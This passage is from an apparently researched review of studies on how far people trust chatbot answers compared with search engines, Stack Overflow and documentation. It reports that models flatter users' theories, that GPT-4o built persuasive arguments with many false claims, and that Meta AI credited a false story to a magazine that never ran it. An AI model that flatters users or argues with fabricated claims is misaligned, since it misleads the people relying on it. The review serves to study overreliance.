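|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt shifted both measures in the same direction, but the differences from the group shown no doubt were not statistically significant. Participants without any AI were the most accurate, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, 65% of answers were right without it and 33% were right with the AI that expressed no doubt. On the questions it got right, having the AI raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

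The AI expressed doubt at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people more careful, which also makes them less accurate when the AI is right. In the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. With the impersonal phrase, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss was 11.7.

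Those figures suggest that random doubt would do harm if the AI were more accurate. If it were right on 90% of questions, first-person doubt would gain 0.1 × 8.4 = 0.8 points and lose 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, for a net loss of about 2 points. The impersonal phrase would lose about 9. Kim and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the calculation shows why a disclaimer on every reply is a poor substitute for expressing doubt when the AI is likely to be wrong.

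*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI's suggested moves on a board. Hedged wording made the AI seem 27 points less confident and reduced how often people accepted its wrong moves by 21 percentage points. It also made them better at telling good moves from bad ones. The drop in accepting wrong moves only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so its size is uncertain.

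Forum users are familiar with hedged answers. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted certain and uncertain phrases in text from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared less often in answers (104) than in questions (280), where people write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error". A reader used to forums might therefore assume that the writer of an unhedged reply has no doubts. That would be a mistake with a chatbot that writes in the same tone whether or not its answer is reliable.

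### A voice, the word "I" and a warm manner

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested two features that might make an LLM seem human. They had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The replies were the same except for their opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Everyone read the replies, and some people also heard them in a synthetic voice.

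In the study by Cohn and colleagues, people who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its replies as more accurate. This agrees with the voice-assistant results of Anderl and colleagues, who also found that people were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information. Cohn and colleagues did not analyse right and wrong replies separately, so their higher ratings can't show whether the voice made people easier to mislead.

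The word "I" had no overall effect on perceived accuracy, but it raised accuracy ratings for replies about medication and lowered them for replies about careers. The researchers suggest that "I" may make a reply sound like expert advice on medication but personal opinion on careers. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a guess. The test was also weak, because "I" appeared only in an opening line that people saw 20 times and may have stopped reading. Neither feature changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole.

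In the medical experiment, by contrast, the first person seemed to matter. "I'm not sure" made people less willing than "It's not clear" did to use the system in future. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of people in the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The pronoun may matter mainly when it changes the meaning, in this case by showing whether the uncertainty comes from the AI or from the evidence.

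A chatbot's personality also affects trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding what the other person thinks and feels) predicted trust and perceived usefulness. People could therefore trust a warm chatbot more than its accuracy justifies, but trust ratings alone can't show whether they then accept more wrong answers.

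### When a chatbot takes the user's side

LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Programmers make this more likely when they describe a bug along with their own theory of the cause. A chatbot that accepts the theory will be pleasant to use, but it may lead them to look in the wrong file.

An experiment on conspiracy theories gives some indirect evidence of how people judge an LLM that agrees with them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random.

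Participants thought better of the LLM when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 on a scale of 1 to 5), found it more collaborative and felt it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, and they did not find the LLM more biased. In a second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, people still preferred the arguments for the theories, even though 23% of the model's checkable claims in favour were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against.

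The participants had chosen theories they found at least partly credible, so an LLM that supported the theory was also supporting their judgement. This resembles sycophancy, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of sycophancy, because arguments for a conspiracy are often more surprising than arguments against one, and people may have enjoyed the novelty. A better experiment would give the same wrong technical answer to people who had already suggested it and to people who had not.

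### Persuasion by weight of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by LLMs. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, and most of them talked with a model that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

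For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Some came from the psychology of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

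When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore exposed people to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about two. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.

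Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors may be a by-product of including more material. This is still a concern for readers, because a false claim apparently strengthens an argument as much as a true one.

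The experiments on conspiracy theories had similar results. In the first, the LLM raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not reliable. However, 16% of people given arguments against the theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those given arguments for it. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against them still lowered it by 11.0. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

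A short explanation can have a similar effect to a long conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early LLM. For news headlines, a wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

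The title's claim that deceptive explanations beat honest ones is less well supported, because it is based on how far people moved from their first rating. If someone already doubts a false headline, an honest explanation can lower their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can raise it a lot. The paper also prints an example from its trivia questions with the labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which concern headlines.

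Readers caught some bad reasoning. False headlines gained less belief when the stated reason, even if true, would not have made the headline true. But people who did well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably better protected from deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading one.

A chatbot's explanation of the insecure XML code could easily pass this sort of scrutiny. It might correctly state that the code reads the document into memory and writes it out again with indentation. Every step follows and supports the claim that the code will format the file. The explanation is dangerous because it doesn't mention that the code is insecure.

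### Facts or conversation?

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they already held, and that the reduction was still present two months later. This could have happened because the LLM supplied facts, seemed neutral, wrote at length, was polite or answered people's objections. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people.

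| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 |
| LLM told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| About half as many words | 13.8 |
| Described to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the LLM argued without facts, differed clearly from the ordinary one. The LLM instead used stories and comparisons and asked people to consider those affected by the events. It built as much rapport as the ordinary version but changed people's beliefs only about a third as much.

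The other versions could still differ, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the ordinary effect. It would have missed a warning that reduced persuasion by a quarter. The work is also not an independent replication, since it comes from the team that made the original discovery. However, research on elections by Lin and colleagues (2025), which the paper cites, also found LLMs much less persuasive without factual claims.

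A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared a conversation with a single message written for each participant. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, the single message by 11.8 and a chat on an unrelated subject by 1.4. After adjustments, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained results similar to those of the conspiracy experiment, although they emphasised what conversation adds, while the other team emphasised how much of the effect remains without it. They found conversation "substantially more persuasive" than a fixed 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The fixed message therefore kept 71% (1 ÷ 1.41) and 66% (1 ÷ 1.52) of the effect, both within the margin of the conspiracy experiment. Even the added effect may not come from interaction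 itself, because the political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to include many more facts than a 200-word message.

### Style, evidence and tailoring

Smooth style alone does not explain these effects well. The same LLM wrote the version without facts, which presumably read as well as the others but persuaded few people. No version presented good evidence in clumsy prose, so style could still matter when combined with facts. If it does, a forum expert who writes badly might lose readers whom a chatbot would keep.

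Apparent evidence explains more, including why the fact-based instruction worked in politics and why the conspiracy conversations without facts failed. It may also explain why long explanations raised confidence in the exam answers, since a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. Halving the length of the conspiracy conversations did not visibly weaken their effect, but the shorter version still had nearly 600 words and about 18 factual claims. Going from no explanation to 100 words is a much bigger change than going from 600 words to 1,200.

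The evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is mixed. Giving the models personal information, including people's own explanations of their views, increased political persuasion by only 0.4 points. But the models in the comparison group could still learn people's reasons during the conversation, so this result measures the benefit of knowing those reasons in advance. The single message about conspiracy theories was also tailored, but it wasn't compared with an untailored version, so how much the tailoring helped is unknown.

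Believing that AI is a superior source mattered less. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by nearly 11 points. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which the effect was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

If people are persuaded mainly by facts, an LLM has an advantage over a human opponent, who can't recall and type as many in a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

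### From political opinions to working code

Studies of political persuasion are an imperfect guide to how people respond to technical advice, partly because most political opinions can't be marked right or wrong. If a conversation changes someone's view on housing policy, that shows influence but not necessarily overreliance. The conspiracy experiments are more relevant because fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. In nearly all these studies, the researchers also told the LLM to persuade people. When a programmer asks for help with a file, the LLM is usually trying to solve the problem and may give reasons only in passing.

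Testing makes a larger difference. If a chatbot invents a function name, the program fails within seconds, however good the explanation. Specific details make an answer more convincing, but in programming they also make it easier to check, because a version number or setting either exists or doesn't. A voter who hears 25 claims about immigration can't check them as quickly.

Some technical advice, however, is like political argument in that it is hard to test before deciding. For example, it is hard to test in advance whether a database will cope with ten times the traffic, or whether a library will still have maintainers in five years. People choose between such options largely by weighing arguments, so a long list of plausible reasons could sway them much as it swayed the voters.

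Programmers may also be easier to influence than voters in one respect, because they often ask about things they have no opinion on yet. The people answering exam questions had no opinion beforehand either, and they mostly adopted the LLM's answer. If the programmer with the XML file runs the code and it works, that will seem to confirm everything in the explanation, including any assurance that the code is safe.

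## Are chatbot users more confident than search users, and are they right to be?

In the experiments on format and wording, researchers decided what people read, but someone with a real problem decides what to ask, whether to ask again and when to stop. Those decisions can affect whether people get past a bad answer, so other researchers have given people a task to do with either a chatbot or a search engine.

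Chatbot users in these experiments generally finished faster than search users. They were at least as accurate when the chatbot had good information, and far less accurate when it didn't. The evidence on whether they were more confident is mixed, since some studies found more trust in chatbots and others found more trust in search. The studies more consistently found that people felt just as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. Many of the experiments used models from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but people's habits have probably changed less.

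### Choosing a delivery vehicle

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people in the US to imagine running an urban delivery service. Participants made five choices, each between two SUVs, and the better SUV was always the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine that used Bing's results or a tool that used GPT-3.5, the most advanced OpenAI model they could build on in spring 2023.

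The GPT-3.5 tool answered in sentences, showed no sources and could not refer back to earlier questions. It offered little of the social presence people feel in a chat, so the experiment mainly compares getting an answer with getting a list of links.

Four of the tasks involved popular vehicles that the model usually described correctly. The last task, which was the same for everyone, included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to report the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

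| | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, four routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, misleading task | 93% | 47% |
| Overall experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Users of the LLM tool finished the routine tasks in half the time with no measurable loss of accuracy, but their answers on the misleading task were about as accurate as a coin toss.

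Whether people chose the right vehicle on that task depended on how they phrased their questions. Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's wording, while the seven who got a correct answer had tended to rewrite it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries chose correctly. They probably asked simpler questions, which the model answered correctly, and don't seem to have caught a mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about that vehicle again.

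Both groups rated the reliability of their results highly, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5, with no statistically reliable difference between them. Spatharioti and colleagues did not ask how confident people were in each choice, so the experiment can't measure overconfidence directly. But the tool had just misled half of one group, and most of those people evidently didn't notice, because their group rated it as highly as the other group rated the search engine.

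Search also had an advantage because it often led people to ready-made comparison pages that listed both measurements for both vehicles, so some people needed only one query. It has a similar advantage when a programmer looks up a well-documented setting, but not when the answer is spread across three release notes and a bug report.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment with three tasks, all 120 people used an LLM tool. The researchers switched to the older GPT-3 because it provided the probability of each number it generated. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green, another saw only the red coloring, and a third saw plain text.

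On the misleading task, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The colours worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people who began with a full comparison question, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a follow-up on the misleading task, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous task, where the answer was right. Only 2 of the 19 with plain text asked a follow-up on either task.

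The experiment's design favoured the colours. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the misleading task, so the red marks appeared where the mistakes were, and asking again produced the right number. Even so, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle. An ordinary chatbot can assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then appear in green, and repeating the question might produce the same wrong answer.

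### Equal averages, different mistakes

A study that reports only average accuracy can make a chatbot and a search engine look equally good when their users tend to get different questions wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its users mostly accept its answers, so they get 95% of those 80 questions right but only 20% of the other 20. Search users get 80% right on both sets, so both groups average 80% overall.

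| Right answers | Search users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| On the 80 questions the chatbot gets right | 64 | 76 |
| On the 20 questions the chatbot gets wrong | 16 | 4 |
| On all 100 | 80 | 80 |

The chatbot's users gain 12 right answers where it is right and lose 12 where it is wrong, and the average shows neither. More generally, if the chatbot is wrong on a share *e* of questions:

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain when right − e × loss when wrong

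Gains and losses balance when e = gain ÷ (gain + loss). In the vehicle experiment, the gain was 3 percentage points and the loss was 46, so the LLM tool would lower average accuracy if more than about 6% of tasks were misleading. The 3-point gain was not statistically reliable, so the true balance point could be lower. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, having an AI that expressed no doubt raised accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 32 when the AI was wrong, so the balance point is about 26%.

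The two figures differ largely because of how well people did without the LLM. Vehicle shoppers with a search engine were already right more than 90% of the time. A chatbot has to be very accurate to help people who do that well on their own, though even a mediocre one can help people who would otherwise not find the answer.

Averages also don't show whether people make the same mistakes. If five colleagues search separately for the answer to each question in the table and go with the majority, they are right 94% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. Five colleagues who use the same chatbot are right 81% of the time, because the majority is almost always right on the 80 questions but right only 6% of the time on the other 20. Asking a colleague who used the same chatbot adds almost nothing. Real search users share mistakes too, because they open the same top results, so the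 true gap is smaller.

### A task on which the chatbot won

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to choose correctly than Google users. Each of the 1,526 participants, a representative sample of the US population, used one of the two tools to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks by criteria that the researchers had set. The result differs from that of the vehicle experiment, which had a much smaller sample and could suggest that search is the safer choice.

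The difference was larger for the theme parks, because the relevant facts were harder to find. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, which describes the same experiment, 59% of ChatGPT users identified the best park, compared with 39% of Google users. Guessing among three parks would be right 33% of the time, so the Google users did only slightly better than chance. If everyone who failed to find the answer guessed, then nearly four in ten ChatGPT users found it, compared with fewer than one in ten Google users.

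Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited other websites, while 73% of the Google users did. Comparing several sites was key to success for Google users, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, yet ChatGPT users chose correctly more often on average. They could still have done badly wherever ChatGPT was wrong, as people did in the vehicle experiment.

Participants said they would rather use Google in future, even though it had served them worse. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions attributes this partly to habit and trust in search engines. The preference does not fit critics' worry that people trust chatbots more than their accuracy justifies, though preferring a tool is not quite the same as believing its answers.

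Preferences also depend on the task. *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had 128 people plan a trip, using web search and then an LLM. People planning a distant trip, such as one next year or to a faraway country, liked the LLM more and found it more credible than people planning a nearer one did. Everyone used the LLM second, which may have affected how they compared the tools, but the order can't easily explain the difference between near and distant trips. Yang and colleagues suggest that people want an overview for distant plans and exact details for near ones. The programming equivalent might be choosing a database for next year's project rather than fixing a server tonight, and advice that gives an overview is harder to test.

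### Confidence rises after almost any search

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments. People answered each question before and after looking it up on a screen that showed Bing results beside a GPT-3.5 chat, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical evidence on a treatment.

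| Question (correct answer) | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

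Average accuracy across the four questions went from 64% to 61%, while average confidence more than doubled, from 2.5 to 5.5. People ended up slightly more confident in the false claim that traction helps back pain than in the true claim that melatonin helps with jet lag.

After looking things up, most people answered yes to every question, which may have been because what they read tended to favour treatments. If so, most would be right when a treatment works and wrong when it doesn't, but they would feel equally well informed in both cases.

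The chat can't be blamed for all of this, because participants chose their own tools and most used both on the two questions where accuracy fell. Only 14% relied on the chat alone for the antioxidants question and 5% for the traction question. Mayerhofer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which ordinary web searching raised confidence whether or not people found the right answer. From the comments of 22 people thinking aloud as they worked, the researchers concluded that participants misplaced their trust in both tools, but more so in the chat, where the answers were easy to get and looked perfect. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comments don't measure how much confidence the chat added.

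Studies that compare trust directly have produced conflicting results. In *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people looked up health questions with Google and with ChatGPT, using the July 2023 version of GPT-4 without web access. They trusted the information from ChatGPT more than the information from Google, as did participants in the 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues. But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large, representative US sample, in which people trusted AI search less than traditional search on average.

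The large sample deserves more weight as a guide to the public, because Sun and colleagues recruited their participants through a university. The products also differ, and a single figure for "trust in AI" combines them. A chatbot without web access leaves users with only its answer to go on. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems such as Bing Chat, which return written text with citations, and people may reasonably trust such a system for different reasons.

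Asking people about a tool may not reveal much about how they treat its answers, either. Sun and colleagues found that people who trusted Google more also tended to trust the information they found with it, but found no such link for ChatGPT. With only 21 participants, this difference could easily be chance. If it holds up, though, a programmer who says in a survey that they distrust chatbots might be no more skeptical of a chatbot's answers than anyone else.

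### How much people learn

A person can choose the right answer and still understand little about it. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that this is more likely with an LLM, because it finds and combines sources for people, who learn partly by doing that work themselves. They tested this in seven experiments with a total of 10,462 people.

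Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research* (2025) summarises an experiment in which more than 1,100 people researched vegetable gardening using Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice. Google users wrote more, used more distinctive words and referred to facts more often. Another experiment gave nearly 2,000 people the same gardening facts, either in one AI summary or across several mock web pages. Again, those who read the separate pages engaged more deeply and remembered more, so the difference can't come only from ChatGPT supplying fewer facts. However, separate pages may take longer to read, and the extra time alone could help people remember.

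PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* reports that the chatbot users felt they had learned less than the Google users did, and that they put less effort into their advice. This doesn't fit the idea that fluent answers fool people into thinking they are experts.

Search engines may inflate people's confidence in their own knowledge more than chatbots do. Earlier research found that people who look things up online come to overrate their own knowledge, as if they had remembered the information instead of finding it. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments on whether digital agents, which make a search feel more like dealing with a person, have the same effect. Using an agent did not raise people's opinion of their own knowledge, and using a humanlike one may have lowered it. Perhaps people remember more easily that an answer wasn't their own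 when it seemed to come from someone else.

Confidence in an answer differs from confidence in oneself. *The paradox of information abundance* (2025) describes an experiment with how-to questions, the closest of these studies to technical help. People found ChatGPT's detailed answers more trustworthy and informative than Google's short ones, but did better on a surprise multiple-choice test after reading Google's. This may be partly because short texts are easier to remember. Longer explanations also raised confidence in the exam-question experiments, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment that fits the same pattern. ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, while search engine users engaged more deeply with their research.

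A programmer who has to indent one XML file and will never use XML again loses nothing by forgetting how it works, but one who will maintain the program for years needs to know what an external entity is, and a finished answer gives them less reason to find out.

### Do today's chatbots deserve more trust than search?

Chatbot users are right to be more confident than search users if they are also right more often. If chatbot users get the right answer 90% of the time and search users 80% of the time, chatbot users should be 10 points more confident. If they are 25 points more confident, 15 of those points are misplaced. If the two groups are equally confident, at least one is overconfident or underconfident. The Google users in the theme-park experiment probably trusted search too much, and the people who asked about the 4Runner trusted that one answer too much.

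Experiments from 2023 can't settle how much trust current products deserve. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares products as they stood in July 2026, at least for news. For the test, the US broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

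NewsGuard asked the six chatbots that Americans use most, all with web access, the 30 questions. NPR entered them into four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex) and also collected the AI summaries that the first three show above their results. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion.

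Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures, in which a chatbot did not challenge the story at all or every relevant link on a search engine's first page repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often than either.

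The chatbots did better even though this comparison favored the search engines. A results page with nine links repeating a false story and one disputing it would pass, although a reader would still have to open the right link and believe it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for new sources outside his field.

The AI summaries matter because many people see them without having asked for an AI. Google's usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google's summary appeared for all but three of the questions, and Bing's for fewer than half. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask questions like these.

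Google has a point about the questions, which were all about false stories. A chatbot that called every claim propaganda would have scored perfectly. The test therefore measures how often each source fails to reject a false claim, but not how often it rejects a true one, and measuring discernment requires both. The test was also small, with 30 questions about 15 stories.

The marking scheme did reveal a misleading answer that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the claim as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Six paragraphs later, it added that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stops after the first paragraph misses that caveat and believes the story, much as someone who copies code from Stack Overflow without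 reading further misses the comment below it.

### Differences between chatbots

Other audits suggest that results depend heavily on the product and the claim. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Comparing that rate with NPR's results doesn't show that chatbots have since improved, because the claims, products and scoring all differed. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) covers an August 2026 NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

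Chatbots can give very different answers to similar questions. In NPR's test, ChatGPT answered a question about a petition against Taiwan's president by noting that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from an audited count. In other tests by NewsGuard, DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin by citing Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site in a network of fake news outlets. All three answers could read equally well, and someone who used only one of these chatbots would have no reason to suspect that the others answered differently.

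Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are less accurate when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and that published fact-checks may greatly improve their answers. The same mechanism may apply to technical errors, although most of those don't come from propagandists. Warnings about XML external entities are plentiful, so a current chatbot can probably answer questions about them correctly. It is less likely to be right about a flaw that one person reported last month in the comments on a little-used library. Accuracy on programming questions should be tested directly, not inferred from news audits.

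Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better. This advice comes from one expert's experience, not an experiment, but it is easy to follow, and the people who got a wrong answer about the 4Runner did not ask for a second check.

### A narrower range of answers

Even an accurate chatbot might show people a narrower range of claims than a search would. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured this for 27 LLMs released between late 2022 and 2025 in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). They asked each model about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, in 200 different ways per topic. They broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 of Google's top results on each topic.

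Their score comes from ecology, where researchers use it to measure the diversity of species. If p is the share of all claims that fall into a given group:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

A text with two equally common claims scores 2. If one claim makes up 90% of the total and the other 10%, the score is only 1.4, because most readers would rarely see the second. A score of 2,000 means the text is as varied as one with 2,000 equally common claims.

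The web pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), a news report on the study, wrongly gives 18.7% as the chatbot's shortfall. The real gap is probably larger than either figure because of how the researchers adjusted for the amount of text from each source.

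In most model families, newer releases gave more diverse answers, contrary to predictions that LLMs would steadily narrow what people know. Answers were also more diverse when models could use web pages, scoring about 1,600 in a statistical model of all the systems, compared with about 940 for answers from memory alone. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same claims.

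These scores measure what a crowd sees. One person sees less, because nobody asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways and few people read 40 pages. Someone who opens one search result may well see fewer claims than someone who reads a long chatbot answer. The scores count false claims as well as true ones, so part of the web's lead could be mistakes. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, by Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems and found that the AI systems often covered about as many topics but used different sources. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*, 53% of the websites that Google's AI summary cited did not appear in Google's ordinary results. *How generative AI is changing web search*, a summary by RC Trust, the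 research centre behind the study, adds that these systems condense what they find into one text instead of presenting separate perspectives. A reader may benefit from more sources without seeing that they disagree.

For technical questions, variety matters most when there are several good answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested this kind of variety in two subject areas and found that leading LLMs often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. This may suit a programmer who only wants the XML file indented, since one standard method that works is easier to use than six. But if the standard method is the insecure code from 2009, the model leaves out the safer alternative and everyone who asks gets the same vulnerability.

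## How do programmers judge chatbot answers against Stack Overflow and documentation?

Most experiments so far have used questions about health, shopping or the news, not programming. Programmers can also check an answer by running the code, but in the best-known study of them, participants still missed about four in ten of ChatGPT's wrong answers, although they preferred human answers most of the time. Testing helps least with security, because insecure code usually works. Developers were copying insecure code from Stack Overflow long before chatbots existed. In surveys, developers say they trust AI mainly when they can check its output.

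Nearly all the experiments used GPT-3.5 or other early tools, so their error rates are history.

### Errors in half of the answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the four researchers marked the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted Stack Overflow answer, manuals and tutorials as a guide. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

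The marking was strict, since a single false statement made an answer incorrect. Among the incorrect answers, 54% were based on some misunderstanding of the question, 36% contained a false statement and 28% contained bad code. Only about 15% of all answers (0.52 × 0.28) therefore contained faulty code, though correct code doesn't help much if it solves the wrong problem. One user's web page wasn't showing its file upload button. ChatGPT's answer covered file paths and server settings, while the human answer was to add an identifier to the button's HTML.

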